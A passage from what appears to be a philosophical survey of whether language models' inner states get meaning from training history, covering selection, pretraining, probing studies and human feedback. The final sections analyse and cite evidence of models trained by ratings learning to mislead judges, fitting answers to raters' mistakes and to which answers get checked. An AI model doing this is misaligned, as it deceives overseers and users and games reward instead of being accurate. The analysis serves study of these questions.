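Here *z̄* is a list of the population's average traits, *G* describes the heritable variation in them, and ∇ln *W̄* is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. The equation has the same form as the rule for weights. Average traits move up the slope of fitness, just as weights move down the slope of loss, and heritable variation sets the step size, as the learning rate does for weights.

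*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank 2025) extends the comparison to most methods for training networks. It writes each update as Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ. The force *f* is usually the slope of performance, *M* rescales the step, *b* covers additions such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, *M* is the pattern of variation across a population. When members of the population become almost identical, the slopes across the population become ordinary derivatives, and the formula describes changes to a single set of weights. Once *M* and the other terms are known, the number of individuals of each type makes no further difference to the step.

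This suggests that the kind of change selection produces doesn't require a population, but it doesn't show that the change gives anything a function. Frank presents the formula as a way of dividing any change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. The formula also covers Newton's method for optimisation, and a student who uses that method to find the lowest point of a curve has not given the answer a function.

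The match is closer in the work of Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, who proves that gradient descent can be a faithful simulation of evolution in organisms that reproduce without sex. Imagine dividing a large population into small groups and following the average genetic make-up of one group and its descendants. Selection pushes this average up the slope of fitness, while chance makes it drift. Grimmer derives how much drift there must be in each generation, to a first approximation:

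*W* = μ²*I* − (*V*′ − *V*)

*W* describes the random drift (it is not Lande's fitness), μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and *V* and *V*′ describe the variation within the group before and after. If the variation stays constant, the drift must equal the variation that mutation adds. Gradient descent with exactly this noise is a valid simulation of Darwinian evolution. Adam, a refinement of gradient descent, also needs a small change to its momentum term.

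Under Grimmer's result, ordinary training still differs from evolution, since developers do not normally choose their noise to satisfy this equation. The difference probably matters little for teleosemantics, because noise of the right size would make training a better model of a population without changing why the useful connection in the example became strong. Some philosophers already treat training as selection and ask what it selects for. For example, Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory like Millikan's to an algorithm that turns words into vectors, and concludes that the vectors describe the contexts in which words appear.

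### Demski's version

The comparison with biology matters less if selection is just one kind of optimisation. Abram Demski argues in the forum post *Teleosemantics!* (2023) that a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". On this account, an engineer's careful revisions or a run of gradient descent can give a symbol meaning, with or without a population.

Demski's main argument uses the example of a map and the town it shows. One could learn about the town from the map or about the map from the town, but only the map is about the other. Demski's explanation is that when the two disagree, the mapmaker changes the map, even though moving the streets could also improve the match. In the worked example, training likewise changed the weights and left the targets as they were, so it is the predictor that reflects the targets.

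The theory also allows for large errors. Demski imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London and has a detailed but entirely wrong mental map of their surroundings. On Demski's view, the map is about what the person's map-making was supposed to get right, however badly it went. If a map were instead about whatever it fitted best, it would be hard to explain how someone could be so thoroughly mistaken.

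Demski's version makes it easy to count gradient descent as a source of meaning, but does less to determine what that meaning is. In the example, the developer optimised the predictor to match a column of numbers. While the thermometer worked, that meant optimising it to match the readings, the log and the temperature of the vials. The mapmaker's case seems clearer because we already know the mapmaker is looking at the town.

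### By-products and lucky starts

If training is a kind of selection, we should be able to distinguish what it selected from what merely came along, just as we can distinguish a heart's pumping from the noise it makes. Suppose the small predictor is connected to a lamp that shows whether its output is positive or negative, and nothing depends on the lamp. After four average updates, the lamp agrees with the target every time, so a researcher looking for information about the target would find it there. But training has not given the lamp the function of indicating anything, because the lamp has never affected the loss.

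Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and the properties of things grows with the model's size. So if researchers find a pattern in the clinic's system that rises and falls with the refrigerator's temperature, that correlation alone is weak evidence that the pattern represents temperature.

A better test is to change the pattern and see whether the model's output changes. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of the prompt "I ate these", after which a model should consider "apples" more likely than "apple". If researchers change the model's internal marking of "these" from plural to singular, and "apple" then becomes more likely, the model uses that marking to choose its next word. This shows only what the pattern does now, whereas a selected function depends on what helped during training.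 If the developer saved copies of the model during training, researchers could check that too by making the same change in those earlier copies and measuring how much the error grows.

Features that were useful before training began raise a different problem. Developers usually set a network's starting weights at random, and in a large network some units will respond to something useful by luck. Such units may account for a good deal of what simpler networks can do. The discussion in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* mentions mathematically simplified versions of very wide networks, in which training changes how the network combines the units' outputs but not what each unit computes. These versions generally do slightly worse than ordinary networks, and people have mostly tried them on fairly easy problems.

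*Learning and Selection* discusses a similar proposal by the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, that babies have a large stock of mental structures before any experience and that experience determines which of them develop. The paper objects that this looks like sorting, because some structures persist and others disappear but nothing multiplies. Dretske's example of an animal that learns to reach for a peanut suggests a good answer. The animal's brain already responded to the light before it learned to reach, and learning gave that response a function. Similarly, a unit that happens to respond to mentions of cold can acquire a function when training strengthens its outgoing connections because of what it responds to.

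This answer doesn't cover a connection that already has the right strength. If the small predictor had started with *w*₁ at 1 and *w*₂ at 0, it would never have made an error, and training would have changed nothing. Training would have corrected the weights if they had been wrong, but they were right only by luck. A strict historical theory should imply that these weights have no selected function. The case is probably rare in a language model. The weights around a connection keep changing, so even one that was right at the start soon contributes to errors, and training then adjusts it.

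### Functions that come from designers and users

Developers choose what a network predicts, which texts it learns from and how to measure its errors. They make these choices for a purpose, so a model may get functions from the developers' purposes as well as from gradient descent. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* relies on functions of this kind to explain how ChatGPT's sentences can be true.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to use "deployment functions" in place of training history. A system's deployment function is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. Hurshman argued in 2024 that engineers cannot give functions to the parts of a network when they have no idea what those parts do. The paper answers this objection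 with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted the concrete to survive in the sea, so the paper concludes that the minerals have the function of forming plates. Similarly, a part of a network has the function of doing whatever it does to help the whole system serve its purpose.

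This proposal is claimed to suit researchers who study a model's workings to predict failures and make models more useful, because they care about what the parts contribute to present uses, whatever the parts did in training. Yet many failures are hard to predict without the training history. If a developer intends a system to track the temperature of vials but trains it on thermometer readings, its deployment function concerns the vials, but its behavior when the thermometer sticks depends more on what training rewarded.

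Dog breeding suggests how the two sources of function are related. A breeder may want dogs with healthy hearts and choose those with glossy coats, believing that the two go together. The breeder's purpose explains why there was any selection at all, but the breeding selected for glossy coats, and for healthy hearts only insofar as the two really do go together. A developer's choice of loss works in much the same way. The developer's purpose gives the whole system a job and makes it fair to call the system faulty when it fails, but it does not override the history of the parts. Unintended goals are also as much of a problem here as they were for Wheeler's account. If training left the clinic's system with the goal of pleasing its raters, the states that serve this goal might contribute nothing to the job the clinic gave it, and would then have no deployment function.

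*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. By contrast, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses training history to determine what counts as success for a model, drawing on Shea's list of stabilising processes.

### A copy that nobody trained

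The program at the clinic runs on a copy of the model's weights. The developer trained one set of weights and copied the file to many machines, so the clinic's copy has never been through a training update itself. It may therefore seem odd to say that training gave this copy its functions.

The clinic's file meets the three conditions for copying in *Learning and Selection*, which removes most of the oddity. It has the same weights as the original, it exists because of the original, and if training had given the original different weights, the copy would have had those instead. Hearts get their functions less directly. A woman's heart did not directly produce her daughter's, yet the daughter's heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did. The fact that the clinic's copy can no longer learn does not matter either. Butlin argues that when developers stop all learning in a system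 once it performs well enough, what the system does afterwards still results from the learning.

A file that by chance contained the same weights as a trained model would be a digital Swampman. Butlin's claims are about particular running systems, not the algorithms they share, so the file would not inherit anything from the trained model. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski discusses two possible tests. The first requires that some process actually optimised a thing, and the second requires only that the thing is easiest to predict by assuming that some process did. The accidental file would fail the first test and pass the second. Both tests give the same answer for the copies that clinics actually use.

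Copying also provides the population that gradient descent lacks. Developers save several versions of a model, test them, copy the best to many machines and drop the rest, and they often build the next model from the one that did well. Versions vary, pass on their weights and leave different numbers of copies, so this is selection even by the standard of *Learning and Selection*. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) separates this process from training on text. It assumes heredity, variation and selection among models for its results about their evolution, but needs no population for its results about what prediction rewards. Selection among whole models is too coarse, though, to explain much about a single inner state. A developer who keeps one version because it gives better answers keeps all its billions of weights,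 including any that do nothing useful. Explaining why a particular state is there still requires looking at the updates that shaped it.

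## What next-word prediction selects for

Every update in pretraining depends on how well the model predicted the next token. If such updates can give an inner state a function, that function may concern only text. A pattern that helped the clinic's system predict the word "refrigerated" would then be about the word, and no goal built from such patterns could be about cold vials. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction sometimes also selects for states with what they call world-involving functions, which are selected functions whose success depends on things outside language.

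### From a system's job to the content of its states

Butlin argued for the text-only answer in 2021, in the paper where he also explained how a chatbot could share human concepts.

1. A descriptive state has the function of carrying information about something, and that function gives it its content.
2. The parts of a system carry information because doing so helps the whole system do its job. What they represent therefore depends on what matters to that job.
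3. The job of a purely pretrained model, such as GPT-3, is to continue a text in a likely way.
4. So its states represent words, their order and their statistics, and not the things the words stand for.

GPT-3 can represent the word "rash", on this view, but nothing in its job requires it to represent rashes.

Butlin's medical chatbot also receives only text, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about it because its job is to diagnose and advise patients. It would most likely do this by building up a record during the conversation, for instance that the patient has a red patch on one calf and lives in the tropics. Its advice will tend to be good if the record is true of the patient and bad if it isn't. If a patient lies about the patch, the chatbot may fail at its job even though it handles every word correctly.

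One objection is that GPT-3 seems to know things, since it answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly without being shown any example questions. Butlin replies that likely sequences of words correlate with facts. A model can name the king of England before John by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, without representing anything about either king. He prefers this explanation partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

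In Butlin's view, using a purely pretrained model for medicine or history does not make its states about those subjects either. He distinguishes an artefact's proper function, the intended performance that guided its making, from an expedient function, a use that did nothing to shape it. Propping a door open is an expedient function of a dictionary. On his account, only proper functions fix content, because a state's content is supposed to explain behaviour that a process of selection shaped. Putting a purely pretrained model in charge of the clinic's refrigerator would therefore not make its states about vaccines. Those who think deployment functions also fix content would disagree.

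Butlin's argument is weakest where it moves from the function of the whole model to the content of its parts. The gap is similar to one that Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* as the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model only predicts tokens because developers pretrained it to predict them. They mainly target people who deny that models can reason, whereas Butlin is discussing content. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but a frog's prey signal is about food rather than offspring, because the signal helped frogs reproduce by helping them catch food. Likewise, a state that survived pretraining because it reduced prediction error might be about whatever enabled it to reduce that error.

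### Why prediction could favour tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that this prediction may serve. They argue that there are far more possible descriptions of situations than situations. A model could memorise the descriptions, or it could work out which situation a text describes and predict the words from that. The second strategy needs far fewer weights, so training should favour it.

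They support this with a mathematical link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token probability *p*, an ideal code needs log₂(1/*p*) bits to record that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The prediction loss is the total number of bits, so a model that predicts a text better can also compress it further. They argue that when a structured part of the world produced the text, the best compression reflects the causes that produced it.

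A small example shows when this argument works. Suppose three nurses check a clinic's refrigerator with separate thermometers, and each writes "cold" or "warm" in the log. The refrigerator is cold half the time, and each entry is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A model that predicts the third entry from the first two can be right at most 82% of the time. Given the refrigerator's true state, it could be right 90% of the time. An inner state that matched the refrigerator more closely would therefore improve the predictions. On Shea's test, the content of an inner state is the condition whose stronger correlation with that state would most improve success. Here the test favours the refrigerator's condition over the log entries.

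The example also shows why memorising is inefficient. With twenty nurses, the first nineteen entries can form 524,288 combinations. A model could store a prediction for each combination, but it could predict just as well from a single running estimate of whether the refrigerator is cold.

Now suppose that all the nurses read the same thermometer, which is wrong 10% of the time. Their entries always agree, so the model can predict the third entry perfectly by copying the first. Knowing the refrigerator's true temperature wouldn't improve the prediction, and the internal state that drives it is better described as being about the thermometer reading. Common misconceptions are similar, because people who share a source also share its mistakes. Prediction therefore rewards tracking the world when writers' errors are independent, but tracking what writers believe when they make the same errors.

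This makes the prospects for pretraining better than Butlin allowed, but they vary by subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar limit, claiming only that pretraining can give states world-involving functions in some domains. In a 2026 post about the paper, they say they make this claim "more tentatively" than the one about feedback training. The argument from efficiency also describes what a good predictor would do, and actual networks may do something else.

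Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that examples in a prompt could also give a model's states functions that concern the world. Given a few colour names, each followed by its numerical code, a model can often supply the code for a new name without any change to its weights. Some research indicates that transformers do this by running something like gradient descent within a single pass over the prompt. If so, they argue, the examples set a temporary objective, which concerns the world when the task does. A manager who showed the clinic's system five past refrigerator faults and the right response to each might then give its states a function without retraining it.

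This proposal is harder to accept than the argument about training. The patterns of activity arise and disappear within one pass, so it is doubtful that any of them exists because an earlier one succeeded. The proposal works only if the pass consists of real successive corrections, and even then a state would have content only for as long as the prompt lasts.

### Othello-GPT

In the best-known experiment on this question, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. The model received only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of a board. Predicting a legal move is difficult without knowing who holds which square, and one move can change the ownership of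 several squares.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. A probe with one hidden layer got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a probe on the same network before training. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in 2023. The network labels squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe that uses those labels reads the board almost perfectly.

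To check that the network used this information, Nanda and colleagues changed its activations to switch a square from "yours" to "mine". The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this completes the case, since the states carry information about the board, they affect the output, and training kept them because they helped to predict legal moves.

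The experiments refute the idea that a network trained on sequences can only store which items tend to follow which. They are less decisive about reference to the world, because the rules determine the board position from the list of moves. The network with the 1.7% error was trained on games that a program generated by picking legal moves at random, so there were no physical discs for its states to be about. If two people played on a real board and a sleeve flipped one disc, the list of moves would stay the same. Othello-GPT's state would also stay the same, and nothing in its training would make that a mistake.

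The clinic's vials are different, because no rule leads from the words in a log to a temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière call games a special case, with a fixed set of pieces and positions and an exact standard of success. Othello-GPT shows that prediction can select for a hidden structure that explains the text. Testing whether it selects for a physical structure requires models that learned from ordinary writing.

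### Colours, cities and dates

Several studies have looked for such structures. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models, including BERT, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a three-dimensional scheme that arranges colours by how similar they look to people. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though none of the models had received an image.

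Geography and history give similar results. Liétard and colleagues (2021) used a model's activations to predict a city's coordinates better than chance, and to predict whether two countries share a border. Larger models gave better predictions. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later trained linear probes that recovered rough locations and dates from the activations of Llama-2 models reading the names of places and events. Along some directions in the activations, events fell in chronological order.

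Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3 could connect words with a layout it had not seen. They drew small grids out of text characters, marked one position in each, and gave the model a few examples of which words described which positions. The largest version described new grids correctly and could apply direction words that were missing from the examples. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole scheme of directions.

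Søgaard cites more recent studies, including one from 2025 by Jha and colleagues, which found that models with different architectures arrange their representations in very similar ways. Other studies found similar arrangements across models of different languages, and across text and vision models. This similarity is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, and a natural explanation is that all the training data came from people living in the same world.

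### Why matching structure is not enough

Rotating every direction by a quarter turn preserves all the relations among the directions, since each still has one opposite and two neighbours. The structure in these findings therefore cannot by itself determine which direction is north. In the rotated-grid experiment, the examples in the prompt determined it.

In Shea's structural correspondences, if state *a* stands in relation *R* to state *b*, then the thing paired with *a* must stand in a corresponding relation *S* to the thing paired with *b*. The two relations can be of different kinds, so distance in activation space can mirror difference in colour. This makes correspondences very easy to find. Ten states arranged along a line match ten events ordered by date, ten cities ordered by latitude and ten asteroids ordered by size. A theory that relied on matching alone would imply that the states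 represent all of these.

Iwan Williams addresses this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Following Shea, he requires that a system exploit the correspondence, and divides this requirement into two conditions.

Williams's causal sensitivity condition requires that the relations among a system's inner states make a difference to what the system does. This excludes a chance match between the hues of someone's neurons and the objects in a room, since nothing in the brain responds to those hues. For language models, Williams cites work by Merullo and colleagues on questions about capital cities. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland, some of its layers added a particular vector to the activations. The researchers added the same vector in runs about other countries, where it often turned "China" into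 "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculatively suggests that the model might compute the offset between "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". If so, the relation between the vectors would affect the model's answer.

Success relevance requires that the system do better at its tasks the more closely its inner structure matches the outer one. Patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but a closer match would not help the frog to eat. This rules out the asteroids, but the statistics of the training text are much harder to rule out. Colours that look alike also appear in similar sentences, so a model could match the similarities between colours merely as a side effect of matching those between sentences.

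Which match contributes to success depends on what counts as success, and Williams takes this from a model's training history. Pretraining rewards probable continuations and penalises improbable ones, whether or not they are true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would have made a good prediction, because most people would keep writing "Warsaw" for a while.

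Williams leaves open whether a purely pretrained model represents only text, whereas Butlin concluded that it does. A model might rely on the real arrangement of countries and capitals as a step towards predicting words. For instance, when it continues a text by somebody who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then adjust its answer away from it. Another model might rely directly on patterns of word co-occurrence. Both models would have the same task and could give the same answers.

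He proposes an experiment to tell them apart. Researchers would adjust a layer's activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the pairs that occur together most often in text. The two sets of pairs sometimes differ. "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". For a purely pretrained model, whichever adjustment improved its token prediction more would show which structure the model exploits.

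In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) used probes on two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, to find directions in the activations that correspond to latitude and longitude. They then moved the activations for a city towards or away from its real coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped slightly. Williams questions the choice to score answers by whether they were true, since these models had been trained only to predict text. Williams also points out that the experiment did not test moving activations towards patterns of co-occurrence, so it does not show whether the match with real coordinates or the match with those patterns mattered.

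The proposed experiment is the right one, and researchers could in principle run it on the clinic's system. They would need to find a state that varies with the temperature in the system's log, and then a body of text in which what people wrote about refrigerators differed from how cold they were. Such text would be hard to find. Where nearly everyone writes the truth, adjusting the system to match the text more closely is almost the same as adjusting it to match the facts more closely.

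### Meaning without reference, and reference from within

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) avoid the problem by separating meaning from reference. In Søgaard's summary, they hold that a model's words get their meaning from their relations to other words and don't refer to anything. They point out that many words people find meaningful "have no discernible referent at all". On this view, a model that treats "she bought a car" as implying "she bought a vehicle" has grasped part of what "car" means, even if none of its states is connected with cars.

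This fits much of what language models do well, and may be a good account of words such as "if" and "although". It helps less with goals. A system whose words had only this kind of meaning could infer from "keep the vaccines cold" that the refrigerator door should stay shut, but its inferences would not determine which objects have to be cold to fulfill the goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the related objection that any number of different networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something beyond consistency has to explain why a system's network fits the actual world.

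Søgaard thinks the inner relations can supply reference as well. Language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so most of the time they have to guess the next word. Similarly, a person who knows Shakespeare's sonnet will remember that "viewest" completes "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou", but everyone else will have to guess. He argues that good guesses require a world model, by which he means a broad network of concepts whose relations people can recognise, such as cars being vehicles.

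He then cites the similar ways that models of different languages arrange words. When the English words "dog", "cat" and "horse" stand in nearly the same relations as "Hund", "Katze" and "Pferd", existing programs can line up the two sets and produce a bilingual dictionary without having seen any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax, or only how words relate to one another within a language.

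This supports what he calls weak reference, a link between a model's representations and some other representation of the world, such as another language or an image. The dictionary program does not establish strong reference, which would be a link to the things themselves. A program could use English and German fantasy novels to match "dragon" with "Drache", though there are no dragons for either word to refer to. Thermometer readings also represent the world, so weak reference could connect the clinic's goal to the readings as easily as to the vials.

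Søgaard thinks that a model's inner structure naturally fixes the reference of words such as colour terms, while proper names get theirs from chains of communication. This division is sensible because "red" has a distinctive place among the colours, whereas the manager's message, rather than anything in the model's structure, distinguishes one of two very similar refrigerators from the other.

He also objects to any view on which a model needs feedback training to refer. Suppose a pretrained model is so good that feedback training leaves all its weights unchanged. On such a view, he says, the model would refer after this training but not before it, though nothing in it had changed. But a strict teleosemanticist can deny that the model would begin to refer, since feedback that changed no weights selected nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a harder case, in which a model that had only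 pretraining happens to end up with the same weights as one that also had feedback training. They reply that the model with only pretraining has whatever content pretraining gave it, but lacks the content that the other model got from feedback training. Anyone who rejects the teleosemantic verdict on Swampman will reject this one too.

### Images and bodies

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière use an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, to test whether all these difficulties come from how little text conveys, so that a model with richer data would escape them. The implant records everything a person sees, hears and feels, along with every movement they make. Developers fit millions of people with it at birth and use the recordings to train a network, the S-model. The network receives a few seconds of somebody's experience and predicts the next few seconds,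 much as a language model predicts the next token.

The S-model would connect the word "refrigerator" with the hum, the light and the cold air on the hand. But like a language model, it has never opened a refrigerator and has learned from records that people produced by dealing with the world. The recordings contain far more information about refrigerators than text does, which Coelho Mollo and Millière treat as a difference of degree. If learning from records prevents a language model from representing the world, it should prevent the S-model too.

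They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Linking a word to a picture only links one representation to another, which leaves open what connects the picture to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that only the link between representations and things matters to this problem, but denies that they have solved it.

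They use CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, as an example of a model for which images are not sufficient. They doubt that it represents anything in the world, because its training rewards only correct matching. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their argument about text. A photograph and its caption are two imperfect records of one scene, like two nurses' log entries, so a model that has to match them should also do better by estimating what the scene contains. The case for world-involving content is therefore either stronger for CLIP than they allow or weaker for pretraining on text.

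Their case about bodies is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps a robot can carry out. The success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the language model's weights, so the robot's body gives the model's states no new functions. RT-2 also starts from a pretrained model, but its developers trained it further to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a result. Some of its states may therefore have survived training because they carried information about where an object was, which helped the robot grasp it.

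## What human feedback and automatic scoring select for

When a robot misses an object, the miss can directly correct the model that controls it. A text-only model gets no such direct correction, but after pretraining, its developers usually train it further on scores for whole answers. An answer that is likely as text can still score badly because it is false, so this stage may give the model's states functions that depend more on the world. How much more depends on who or what scores the answers.

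### How ratings change a model

Suppose a developer wants a model to give good advice about storing vaccines. One prompt reads, "Our refrigerator fell to −3 °C overnight. Can we still use the hepatitis B vaccine?" In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. One says no, because freezing ruins this vaccine, and another says yes, because cold preserves vaccines. Human raters then choose the answer they prefer, and the developer collects such choices for thousands of prompts.

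People could not rate every answer a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Developers usually fit these numbers so that the gap between two answers predicts how often raters prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is 2.2 higher, it predicts that raters will choose A about 90% of the time.

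The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. A more recent method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the raters' choices without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a similar limit on how far the model can move.

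### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on an imaginary case of DPO in which judges rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Suppose some pattern of activity in the model carries information about whether freezing damages a vaccine, and training strengthens the pattern because it helps the model write the answer the judges prefer. The pattern has therefore acquired the function of carrying this information, and whether it performs that function depends on facts about vaccines, not on which words usually follow which.

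A state can have a function that it often fails to perform, so a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this claim to subjects on which the raters paid attention to accuracy. They also think that rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness gives states world-involving functions, since whether advice helps or harms depends on what happens when somebody follows it. This argument is less convincing, because raters usually judge advice before anyone has followed it.

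Williams reaches a similar conclusion in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* by asking what causes each update. In RLHF, unlike pretraining, raters can mark an answer down because it is false, so its falsity helps cause the change in the weights. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" would lose reward as soon as the raters knew. For a model trained this way, Williams would therefore test whether a closer internal match to the real capitals makes its answers truer, rather than more probable.

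Grindrod objects that feedback training is a "relatively marginal procedure". Pretrained models were already impressive without it, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters. A frog's prey signal, for example, has content but does nothing impressive. This reply is sound. The premise that feedback training is marginal is also less plausible now. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their 2026 post that fine-tuning, the general term for training of this kind after pretraining, has become increasingly central to what models can do.

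### When the raters share a mistake

Raters can reward the truth only when they recognise it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the features of a purely pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those features towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their annotations of a model's outputs. A model that tracked the raters' beliefs would give the same answers as one that tracked the facts, except where the raters are wrong.

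Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 questions about vaccines, and their shared false belief that freezing never harms a vaccine makes them wrong on 100 of the questions. An answer earns one point if it agrees with what the raters believe and nothing otherwise. A model that always states the truth earns 900 points, and a model that always states what the raters believe earns 1,000. The whole difference comes from the 100 questions the raters get wrong, because both models give the same answers to the other 900. In general, if the raters are wrong on a fraction *f* of the questions, the truthful model averages 1 − *f* points per question and the other model averages 1.

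A small share of mistaken questions can therefore have a large effect on the answers to those questions. Suppose that before feedback training the model gives the true answer about freezing 80% of the time, so that the odds of the false answer are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A few raters know better, and the false answer wins 90% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.2 in the reward model's scores. If training reaches its optimum under the usual penalty, then

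new odds = old odds × e^(lead/β)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, the new odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the model gives the false answer 69% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 95% of the time. The raters were trying to make the model more accurate, and on this subject they have made a mostly accurate model mostly wrong.

Checking helps. Suppose the raters look up some of the 100 answers in a reliable manual and reward the true answer whenever they do.

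| Share of the 100 answers that raters look up | Points for stating the truth | Points for stating the raters' original belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 930 | 970 |
| 50% | 950 | 950 |
| 70% | 970 | 930 |

If the model cannot tell which answers the raters will look up, stating the truth scores higher once they look up more than half. If it can tell, it gets all 1,000 points by giving whatever answer the raters will end up with. Mistakes do much less damage when the raters do not share them. If each rater is wrong about a different tenth of the questions, and the model does not know who will judge an answer, no strategy scores higher than stating the truth.

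### What the ratings make a state about

On Papineau's account, a vervet monkey's eagle call is about eagles even if most calls are false alarms, because a false alarm never saved a monkey. But this model's false answers about freezing did earn reward in training. Writing that the frozen vials were usable was rewarded when the raters thought they were, whether or not the raters were right. If reward counts as success, Papineau's account implies that the state that leads the model to write "usable" is about the raters' opinion.

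Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument supports the same conclusion here. On their theory, a state is about whatever it was useful for it to carry information about, and a state that matched the real effects of freezing would have lost points. The judges they imagine rank answers by truth, and the argument works in that case because those judges can tell what is true.

Shea's account may imply that the model's states are about the raters' beliefs even on the other 900 questions, where those beliefs are true. On that account, a correlation does not fix content if it explains success only by way of another correlation. Matching the facts earns the model reward only because the raters believe those facts, whereas matching the raters' beliefs earns reward directly. The argument does not apply to the frog's signal, because the insect fed the frog regardless of what anyone believed about it.

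This argument seems to prove too much. A chemistry teacher's marks shape what a pupil learns, but the pupil's belief that sodium reacts with water is about sodium, not the teacher. One could answer that the pupil, unlike the model, has handled other metals and may one day drop sodium in water. A better answer depends on how the model works out its replies. To predict what the raters will say about vials left at 30 °C, a model could store their opinions one by one. It could instead represent what heat does to vaccines and add an exception for the raters' mistake about freezing. Williams described the same possibility for a pretrained model that continues the writing of someone who is bad at geography. A model of the second sort has a state about heat damage, even though its final answer is fitted to the raters. Researchers cannot tell which sort a model is from the points it earned, so they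 would have to examine its internals.

These possibilities also give different explanations of the mistake when the model writes that the frozen vials are usable. If the model's state is about the vials, the state is incorrect. If it is about what people believe, the state is correct and the people are mistaken, so more training of the same kind would have no error in the model to correct. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system can be competent about the world, at least in understanding it, without representing it. A clinic might accept this in a system that answers questions, but it would be more troubling in one whose goal is to keep vials usable, because the goal might then be about what people think of the vials.

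Ruyant comes close to the same view in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* by applying theories of how scientific models represent their subjects. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers construct. This description suits feedback training, because developers write the instructions raters use to decide what counts as a good answer. But Ruyant's claim is about what the whole model represents, as a scale model represents a bridge. A single state inside the language model might still carry information about vaccines.

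### Whether models learn approval instead of accuracy

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes and that training leads the model to exploit them. Experiments suggest that both happen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage or to programming problems. After RLHF, the judges accepted the model's answers more often, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges tried.

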